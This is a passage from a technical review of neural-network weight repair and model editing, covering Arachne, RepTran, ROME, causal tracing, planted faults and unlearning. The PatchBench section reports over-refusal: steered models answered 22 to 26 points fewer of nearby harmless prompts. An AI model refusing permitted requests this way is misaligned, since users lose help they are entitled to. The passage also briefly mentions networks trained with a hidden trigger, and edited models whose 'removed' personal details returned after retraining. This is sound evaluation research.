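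The researchers also tried a prompt style unlike any of these four wordings. With it, ASTRA's average success rate on the subset of tasks they used rose from 64.7% to 70.9%, while the unrepaired models' rate fell from 17.4% to 13.6%. So the patch did not depend on the wording of the repair prompt. But the new prompt named the required function and its parameters, which was part of what the patch was meant to teach the models.

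Neither test used a different task that needs the same function. A patch that only taught the model to reproduce the reference solution could pass both.

To look for side effects, the researchers repaired the models on 132 general programming problems, one at a time, and checked 32 others after each repair. On the two larger models, the share of correctly predicted tokens rose by 0.45 and 0.81 points. On the smallest, with about a billion weights, it fell by 0.69 points, and the similarity of its code to the reference solutions fell by 4.1%. They used teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token from the correct preceding ones, and did not run the code, so the damage could be larger when the model generates code on its own.

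### Damage close to the repaired failure

Test problems unrelated to a repair are the least likely to reveal its side effects. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) looked for damage close to the repaired failures. Its patches change a model's activations, the numbers it computes while it runs, but not its weights. The results are therefore not evidence about weight repair itself, but tests of weight repair also need to look for damage close to the repaired failures.

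The failures were harmful requests that a model had answered when it should have refused. For each request, a language model generated 19 variants that should also be refused and 10 harmless prompts, five that kept the structure of the original request and five that reused its key words. The researchers tested four methods on four models, with 50 failures per model.

On Llama 8B, a method called CAST raised the share of harmful prompts that the model refused from 31.2% to 81.5%. The model's MMLU score fell by only 0.07 points, from 68.28% to 68.21%, but the share of nearby harmless prompts that it answered fell by 26.3 points, from 97.1% to 70.8%. On Gemma 4B, the MMLU score fell by 0.52 points, and the share of nearby harmless prompts answered fell by 22.0 points.

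A broad benchmark can miss such a loss because few of its questions resemble the repaired failure, just as overall accuracy can hide damage to a single class. CAST also acts only when a prompt produces certain activation patterns, and most exam questions probably don't produce them.

Broad tests are still necessary because a repair can also cause damage on inputs far from those it targets. Another method, AlphaSteer, lowered Mistral 7B's answer rate on nearby harmless prompts by only 3.4 points, but lowered its MMLU score by 10.3.

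Side effects also depend on the type of nearby prompt. AlphaSteer made Llama 8B refuse few harmless prompts that shared key words with the original request, but many that shared its structure. ROME's edits damaged answers to questions about the same subject far more than answers to questions about the same relation. A weight repair for a changed library function would need tests on other functions in that library and on similar calls that were already correct. These tests should check correctness as well as count refusals, since a model can respond and still be wrong.

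Even with suitable questions, the scoring can hide damage. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, examined 2,000 ZsRE questions that researchers use to check whether edits preserve unrelated facts. The unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct agreed with the reference answer on only about 33% of them. With teacher forcing, where the model sees the correct earlier tokens as it predicts each next one, it predicted 40.6% of the answer tokens correctly on the questions where it had agreed and 37.6% on the rest, where it did not have the fact. Many tokens are easy to guess from earlier ones, such as "Institute of Technology" after "Massachusetts". An edit that erased every fact the model had right might therefore lower its score on the first group by only about three points.

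They recommend comparing the edited model with the original, using the probabilities each gives for the first token after the question. This requires no reference answers, and it detects changes too small to alter the answer.

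## Whether a successful repair shows where the fault was

Correcting a failure by changing a few of a network's weights doesn't show that those weights caused it, because there are usually many ways to change the same output. Researchers have tested the inference from repair to cause in two settings. In one, they planted the fault in the network themselves. In the other, they compared the best place to edit a fact in a language model with the place where the model seemed to store it.

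### Why a small repair set is easy to satisfy

Suppose a repair may change only a set *S* of last-layer weights, all of which feed the score of one class. The repair set contains *m* failures of that class, and failure *i* needs a gain of at least *t*ᵢ. If *h*ᵢ lists its features in *S*, the change *δ* must satisfy *m* linear inequalities:

*h*ᵢ·*δ* ≥ *t*ᵢ for *i* = 1, …, *m*

Let the feature lists be the rows of a matrix *H*. If *H* has rank *m*, which means that no row is a weighted sum of the others, the equation *Hδ* = *t* has a solution for every *t*. This condition depends only on the features of the failing inputs, so when it holds, a patch to *S* can correct the scores regardless of what made them too low.

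Changing *m* weights can therefore be enough to repair *m* failures, and there are usually many sets of *m* weights that would work. In a last layer with 512 features, there are about 3 × 10²⁰ ways to choose ten weights to repair ten failures. Many of these choices won't work, because ReLU features are often zero, but even if only one in a million worked, there would still be about 300 trillion.

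The network with three hidden features from the earlier example shows what this means for unseen inputs. Suppose the repair set contains the failure with features (2, 1, 0), which needs a gain of 1, and the one with features (0, 2, 1), which needs 0.3. Any two of the three weights can correct both:

| Weights changed | Change | Length of change | Gain on held-out failure (2, 0, 1), which needs 0.7 | Gain on correct input (1.8, 0, 2), which breaks above 0.8 |
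|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | (0.425, 0.15, 0) | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| First and third | (0.5, 0, 0.3) | 0.58 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Second and third | (0, 1, −1.7) | 1.97 | −1.7 | −3.4 |

All three patches give the right answers on the whole repair set. The first also corrects the held-out failure and keeps the right answer on the input that was already correct. The second loses that right answer, and the third moves the held-out failure further from its right answer. The first pair is clearly the best place for a patch, but the example doesn't include a cause for the low scores, so the first patch's success can't show that the fault was in that pair.

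A repair also doesn't need full rank, because the gains only have to be large enough to correct the failures. The second feature is active on both failures in the repair set, so raising only its weight by 1 corrects both. In general, changing the weight of one ReLU feature can correct all the failures if the feature is active on every failing input.

One limit on this freedom is the need to preserve correct answers, since each correct input adds an inequality. The rank argument guarantees a solution for all the inputs together only if there are at least as many weights as inputs. RepTran changed 472 weights with about 9,000 correct images in its repair set, so the argument does not guarantee a solution that covers them all. A patch that corrects the failures and preserves thousands of other answers is therefore better evidence of where the fault was than one that only corrects the failures.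 It shows that the chosen weights can separate the failures from the correct inputs, but not that they caused the failures.

The other limit is the size of the change. Suppose a failure with features (1, 1.01) needs a gain of 1, and a correct input with features (1, 1) must not gain anything. The weights must then change by (−100, 100). In an earlier layer, such a large change would switch units on and off, which would invalidate the linear calculation.

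### Faults planted in known weights

Sohn and colleagues tested Arachne's ranking of weights by planting faults in trained classifiers. For each fault, they picked one weight at random from those with an above-average gradient and added random noise to it until at least 0.1% of the test predictions changed. Each fault was therefore confined to a single known weight. They repeated the test 30 times for each of three classifiers.

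They scored each ranking by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the altered weight ranks above a randomly chosen unaltered weight. A random order scores about 0.5.

| Classifier | Test predictions changed by the fault | AUC, Arachne | AUC, gradient loss alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.61% | 0.995 | 0.988 |
| Clothing | 0.17% | 0.995 | 0.924 |
| Traffic signs | 4.94% | 1.000 | 1.000 |

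These scores are almost perfect, but Arachne can still leave the faulty weight out of its patch. The clothing classifier has 79,400 weights, not counting biases, so an AUC of 0.9945 means that about 440 of them ranked above the altered one on average, though a few poor runs may account for most of that average. Arachne patches only about eight weights in this network. The test also favors Arachne, which uses gradients to rank weights, because the altered weights all had above-average gradients.

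Sohn and colleagues point out that many weights contribute jointly to natural errors, so any one of them will have a less dramatic effect than in this test. Their own results suggest that locating planted faults more accurately may not lead to better repairs of natural ones. Arachne's full ranking had its largest advantage over gradient loss alone in locating planted faults on the clothing classifier. But when they repaired a random tenth of that classifier's natural errors, patches based on the full ranking corrected 8.7% of them and broke 0.7% of the correct images, compared with 9.5% and 0.8% for gradient loss alone. They never tried to repair the planted faults, so the experiment doesn't show whether Arachne would have corrected the altered weight or compensated for it elsewhere.

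In *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space*, Crayton (2026) tested both diagnosis and repair on networks with 1,218 weights that play a repeated game with two possible actions per round. The networks are recurrent, so they feed their hidden features back into themselves and can remember earlier rounds. The opponent comes from a known population of strategies, so Crayton could calculate the best possible average payoff exactly.

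Crayton planted a fault by changing the action that an optimal network plays in one of its remembered states. This moved one hidden unit's contribution from one action to the other, so reversing it takes two changes to the output weights. A language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, received the network's weights and a description of the game. It had to patch the network and give the shortest sequence of opponent moves that leads to a wrong action. It had no tools and could not test its patch.

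The model made 18 attempts on six faulty networks. It repaired the network in four attempts and correctly diagnosed the fault in five, but did both in only two, so the other two repairs came without a correct diagnosis. Crayton also writes that no reply both misdiagnosed and repaired a network, which can be true only if the replies with those two repairs gave no usable diagnosis. The median patch changed one weight, although reversing the fault required changing two, and two patches made the network worse.

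Each of the four successful patches changed a single weight, and none undid the planted fault. They worked because several policies earn the best possible payoff, and a different single-weight change was enough to reach another of them. A patch counted as successful only if its payoff was within a billionth of the optimum against the whole population of opponents. That test is much stricter than checking a few held-out failures, but a repair can pass it and still be in the wrong place.

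The patches were small partly because the prompt told the model that the network had been "changed in one output". When Crayton described the changed action without this phrase, the median patch grew to two weights, but only two of 18 attempts succeeded, including the two-weight correction that reversed the fault. The fall from four successes to two means little with so few attempts.

### Faults planted through training data

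According to *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, the researchers planted the flaws in the clinical networks mentioned earlier by changing the training data. Training then determined how each network implemented the flaws, so nobody chose the faulty weights. The networks screen requests for radiotherapy plans and should escalate a request to staff if it breaks any of four rules. Other requests go to automated planning. The main networks have two hidden layers of 16 ReLU units and 433 weights and biases.

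One type of flaw came from training data in which one rule was never broken on its own. For example, every training request that broke the rule about the jawbone also broke the rule about the maximum dose, so the network could give the right answer without checking the jawbone. After training, it missed every request that broke only the jawbone rule. Other networks learned an outdated threshold for the dose to the spinal cord, and some learned a hidden trigger.

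The language model Claude Opus 5.5 received the rules and the weights but no data or tools. It identified the broken rule in 16 of 18 flawed networks and repaired all 16, changing a median of three weights or biases. In tests on about 420,000 requests per network, 14 of the 16 repairs introduced no new errors, and the other two introduced 2 and 18. The fine-tuning mentioned earlier changed at least 378 of the 433 numbers.

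The conclusion that each flaw was in about three weights is plausible for the shifted threshold. Each of these networks had a unit that compared the spinal cord's permitted dose with its lowest achievable dose. The unit should have switched on as soon as the permitted dose was too low, but it switched on only at a shortfall of 2.5 to 2.7 gray (the unit of radiation dose). The repairs changed only the biases of one to three such units, which moved the switching point back. The researchers didn't switch the units off to confirm their role, but the repairs did change the mechanism that was wrong.

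For the hidden jawbone rule, the location of the repair shows much less about where the fault was. The four pilot networks had never learned the check, and the language model built it from spare units, using two in the first layer and one in the second of each network. Eleven of these twelve units had been active on fewer than 3% of requests. A unit that is off contributes nothing to the output, so these eleven can hardly have caused the errors.

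Repairs by a simple script confirm that the exact location mattered little. The researchers told the script which rule was broken, and it wrote a detector for that rule into whichever units were least active. It repaired all 18 networks but also broke correct decisions in six of them, as many as 5,074 in one network. Random edits of the same number and size as the language model's had failed. That control shows that the values of the edits mattered, but it doesn't show that the edits had to be in the positions the language model chose.

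The researchers also tried ordinary training on the pilot networks, letting it change only the units in the language model's patches, but this failed to repair the networks. Nearly idle units learned nothing, presumably because a ReLU unit passes on no gradient while it is off. Runs that started from active units caught at most 78% of the missed requests and changed 128 to 1,952 other decisions. The same units could hold a nearly perfect repair, so the failure shows a limit of gradient training and is not evidence that the fault was distributed.

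Some of the written-in detectors used weights as large as 20 million. Every edit with weights of 100,000 or more failed when the network ran in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format that cannot represent them. The rank argument has the same practical limit, because a patch that exists in theory may need weights that the deployed system can't use.

A correct diagnosis may also come from background knowledge. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) argues that a language model may recognize a public dataset and supply labels that the weights don't establish. The clinical study checked for guessing by giving the model the rules without the weights. In all three attempts, the model named the jawbone rule as the most likely problem, but it predicted that the network would escalate too many requests, when the flaw made the network escalate too few. With the weights,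 the model named the correct rule in all nine networks where a rule other than the jawbone rule was hidden, so it must have used the weights. However, simple statistics chosen for each type of flaw could find the same hidden rules and shifted thresholds, which suggests these flaws were unusually easy to see.

### Locating and editing in language models

Researchers chose the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit partly by locating facts in the model. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether this step helps. They located facts with Causal Tracing. In one example, the model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" at a probability of 92.3%. Adding random noise to the words "Space Needle" lowers this to 0.1%. The researchers then run the noisy prompt again while restoring the original outputs of a few adjacent layers. If the probability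 of "Seattle" recovers, those layers carried information about the fact.

Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, which has 28 layers. They then used ROME to replace each fact at nine layers, one layer at a time, and measured the rise in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise. If edits work best where the model stores a fact, layers with a strong tracing effect should be the best ones to edit.

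The study found no relationship between the tracing effect and edit success. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

Part of the explanation may be that ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, leaving little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tested fine-tuning and several other editing tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. The choice of layer explained less of the variation in these tests, yet tracing still increased the share explained by at most 3.2 percentage points. It helped most when the editing task used a noisy prompt and so resembled Causal Tracing.

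They suggest that an edit in one layer can override what earlier or later layers contribute. They think Causal Tracing may correctly show where information travels, while editing shows where an intervention works. They tested only short English statements of fact on two fairly small models, so the results could differ for other behaviours.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested the same inference on a broader behaviour, giving truthful answers. They used Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, the components that pass information between words. An earlier method had ranked the heads by how well a simple classifier could tell true answers from false ones using each head's activity. It then made the model more truthful by adding a fixed vector to the outputs of the 16 top-ranked heads.

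When Wang and Veitch first repeated the edit on 16 random sets of 16 heads, the located heads worked much better. But the methods for finding heads and computing edits used the same activity data, which could have put the random heads at a disadvantage. So they trained the best edit they could find for each set, changing only the heads in that set. Editing the located heads this way worked about as well as training the output weights of all the heads, but editing a random set often worked just as well.

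Because editing sixteen heads might give an editor too much freedom, Wang and Veitch trained edits for 24 single heads chosen at random. Five of these edits worked as well as one trained on all the heads, and none of the five heads had ranked highly in the search for truthful heads. That suggests roughly 200 of the 1,024 heads could each control the behaviour, although the sample is small. The other 19 edits did worse, so location made some difference. But if many heads can each produce the whole effect, a successful edit to one doesn't show that truthfulness is located there.

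Their experiment also raises a problem for random-weight controls in general. A poor editing method can make random locations look worse than they are, so a control needs the best edit available for each location. The random controls for RepTran used the same evolutionary search as RepTran, but that search may have found good values more easily for influential weights. A better search might have found more useful values for the random ones.

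In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) replied to Hase and colleagues that the answer depends on how researchers locate a fact. Causal Tracing measures effects on the final output, so it may favour late components that turn stored knowledge into an answer in the requested format. Guo and colleagues instead looked for the layers that retrieve the fact. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they trained simple classifiers to predict the sport from the model's activity after each layer, then edited the layers where accuracy rose sharply.

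Researchers edited three language models with 7 to 9 billion weights to associate 16 or 64 athletes with different sports, and compared several ways of choosing which weights to edit. The main selections contained equal numbers of trainable weights. When they switched to multiple-choice questions, accuracy on the new answers was over 40% higher after edits to the retrieval layers than after edits at any other location.

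Guo and colleagues also tested whether the old facts were still in the model. They retrained each edited model on the original sports of half the athletes and asked it about the other half. Retraining recovered up to 63% of the supposedly removed facts after edits guided by Causal Tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the retrieval layers. After the Causal Tracing edits, the simple classifiers could also still identify the original sport from the early layers almost perfectly, so these edits had changed the answer without removing the stored fact.

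This result is compatible with that of Hase and colleagues, who mainly measured success on the edited prompt, though they obtained similar results with rewordings. Edits at many different locations can produce the new answer on the edited prompt, but fewer locations work for every format. The advantage also didn't appear in every test. For example, when Guo and colleagues changed the sport of every basketball player, most selections did about equally well. The retrieval stage also consists of whole feed-forward layers, so their results support locating a fact in a stage of the computation, not in a handful of weights.

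The researchers in these three studies did not know for certain where the model had stored a fact. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) controlled this during training. They took 1,200 fictional people, with details such as email addresses and phone numbers, from an existing collection of synthetic profiles and divided them into six groups. When the model trained on details from one group, it could update only a randomly chosen 5% of the weights in most of its layers, with no overlap between groups. The facts were "planted" in the sense that the researchers decided in advance which weights would learn them, though each group's facts were spread over millions of weights.

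They then applied three methods for removing the details of three groups. To measure precision, they calculated how well the size and direction of each weight change distinguished the weights that had learned those details from all others. In the model with a billion weights, SimNPO, a gradient method that can change any weight, was the most precise of the three for email addresses. It scored 0.515, where 0.5 is chance, so its changes were almost unrelated to where the addresses were stored. Yet by the usual output tests, it removed the addresses almost as well as a method that was given the right weights and changed only those, which scored 0.915.

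The difference appeared when Boglioni and colleagues trained the models to answer questions about other people's details. Some of the removed email addresses reappeared, most often after AlphaEdit and a method called MemFlex, less often after SimNPO, and least often after the method that was given the location of the right weights. But for phone numbers and driver's licence numbers, SimNPO resisted this attack as well as that method did. That method also used a different training objective, so its better location may not be the only reason for its success. The rest of the network may also help to retrieve the facts, so the weights it changed need not hold them by themselves.

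### What localized and distributed faults predict

These experiments show what evidence would distinguish a localized fault from a distributed one. The last column of the table lists results that researchers could easily mistake for proof of a localized fault.

| Test | If the fault is localized | If the fault is distributed | Result that fits both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out repair | Correcting the faulty weights fixes nearly all failures of that kind, in every format | A small patch fixes failures that share its features and misses others | A high repair rate when all failures have the same correct answer |
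| Random-weight controls | Equally influential weights elsewhere do much worse, even with the best edit | Equally influential weights elsewhere do about as well | Selected weights beat less influential random ones |
| Agreement between selection methods | Independent methods choose mostly the same weights | Independent methods choose different weights that work equally well | Related methods agree because they favour influential weights |
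| Undoing the patch | Copying the old values into a healthy version of the network causes the failure there | Copying them causes few or no failures there | Restoring the old values in the patched network brings the failure back |
| Growth of the weight budget | A fixed, small budget is enough, however many failures the repair set contains | A more varied repair set needs a larger budget | The repair rate levels off for one small repair set |

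These are only tendencies. Crayton's faults were localized, for example, yet changing a different weight could repair them completely. A distributed fault can also appear localized if all the failures need the same simple correction. Arachne corrected many errors on held-out cat images by making the network answer "cat" more often, which would have worked whatever had caused the errors.

Undoing a repair recreates the original network exactly, so the failures always return, whether or not the repaired weights caused them. Suppose 100 weights each lower the score of the correct answer by 0.01, leaving it 1 too low. Raising the output bias by 1 corrects the failure, and lowering it again brings the failure back, although the bias did nothing to cause it. A better test is to copy the suspected weights into a version of the network without the fault and see whether the failures appear. If the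 fault was planted, that version is the network from before the planting. If the fault arose naturally, it could be a copy saved during training before the error appeared. But the other weights may have changed since then, so the suspected weights might cause no failure in the earlier copy even if they are the source of the fault in the later network.

Agreement between two methods is useful only if they could have disagreed. *Weight Patching* (2026) compares two ways of scoring components of Llama-3.1-8B on a single task. One measures how closely an intervention reproduces a target pattern inside the model, and the other how it changes the probabilities of all possible next words. Both identified nearly the same attention heads and neurons, so the result probably does not depend on the choice of score, but both scores were applied to the same kind of intervention. Boglioni and colleagues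 warn more generally that checking one localization method against another measures only whether they agree, and cite evidence that such methods often pick out the same neurons for different memorized texts.

Disagreement about a fault's location is also hard to interpret. RepTran and ArachneW achieved similar results by changing largely different weights. The fault may be distributed, or it may be localized somewhere neither method found, with each method compensating for it from a different place. The same two explanations could account for the weak overlap between the neurons identified as faulty and the neurons patched in code models.

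Researchers need to test the weight budget with repair sets of different sizes. RepTran's results barely improved beyond 236 weights, as expected if the fault were localized. But its repair sets were small, so by the rank argument a few dozen suitable weights could have been enough to fix those failures, whatever their cause. It would be better evidence of a localized fault if the same small budget still worked after more varied failures were added. Even then, the patched weights could be a control point, where a small change can correct an error that arises elsewhere.

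### Cases in between

The most common intermediate case may be an error that is spread across many weights but can be controlled from one place. In the classifier that was less accurate for women than for men, for example, changing the output bias could shift many answers at once. The single attention heads that Wang and Veitch found may offer this kind of control over truthfulness. Such a repair can be useful and generalize to new inputs, but it leaves the source of the error in place.

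A repair can also succeed somewhere other than where the fault is. Crayton's single-weight patches compensated for a localized fault from elsewhere in the network. In the vision models that received inverted images, editing the first layers corrected a fault that was not in the weights.

Some faults have no location because the network never learned something it needed. The clinical networks had never learned to check the jawbone, so no weight contained a wrong rule about it. A few idle units in such a network can hold the whole repair, but the question of which weights were faulty has no clear answer. Other faults have a known location that is far too large to count as a few weights. Examples are the retrieval layers in the study by Guo and colleagues and the 5% of weights that learned each group of facts in LACUNA.

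A failed repair is also ambiguous. If changing a small set of weights doesn't correct a failure, the fault may be spread across more of the network, but the method may also have chosen the wrong weights or the search may have missed a solution. In the pilot clinical networks, training failed where direct edits to the same units worked. Fine-tuning the weights that Arachne selected changed almost nothing, while an evolutionary search over the same weights corrected many errors. Even when PRDNN proves that no change to a layer will work while the same units stay on, that layer may still have contributed to the fault.
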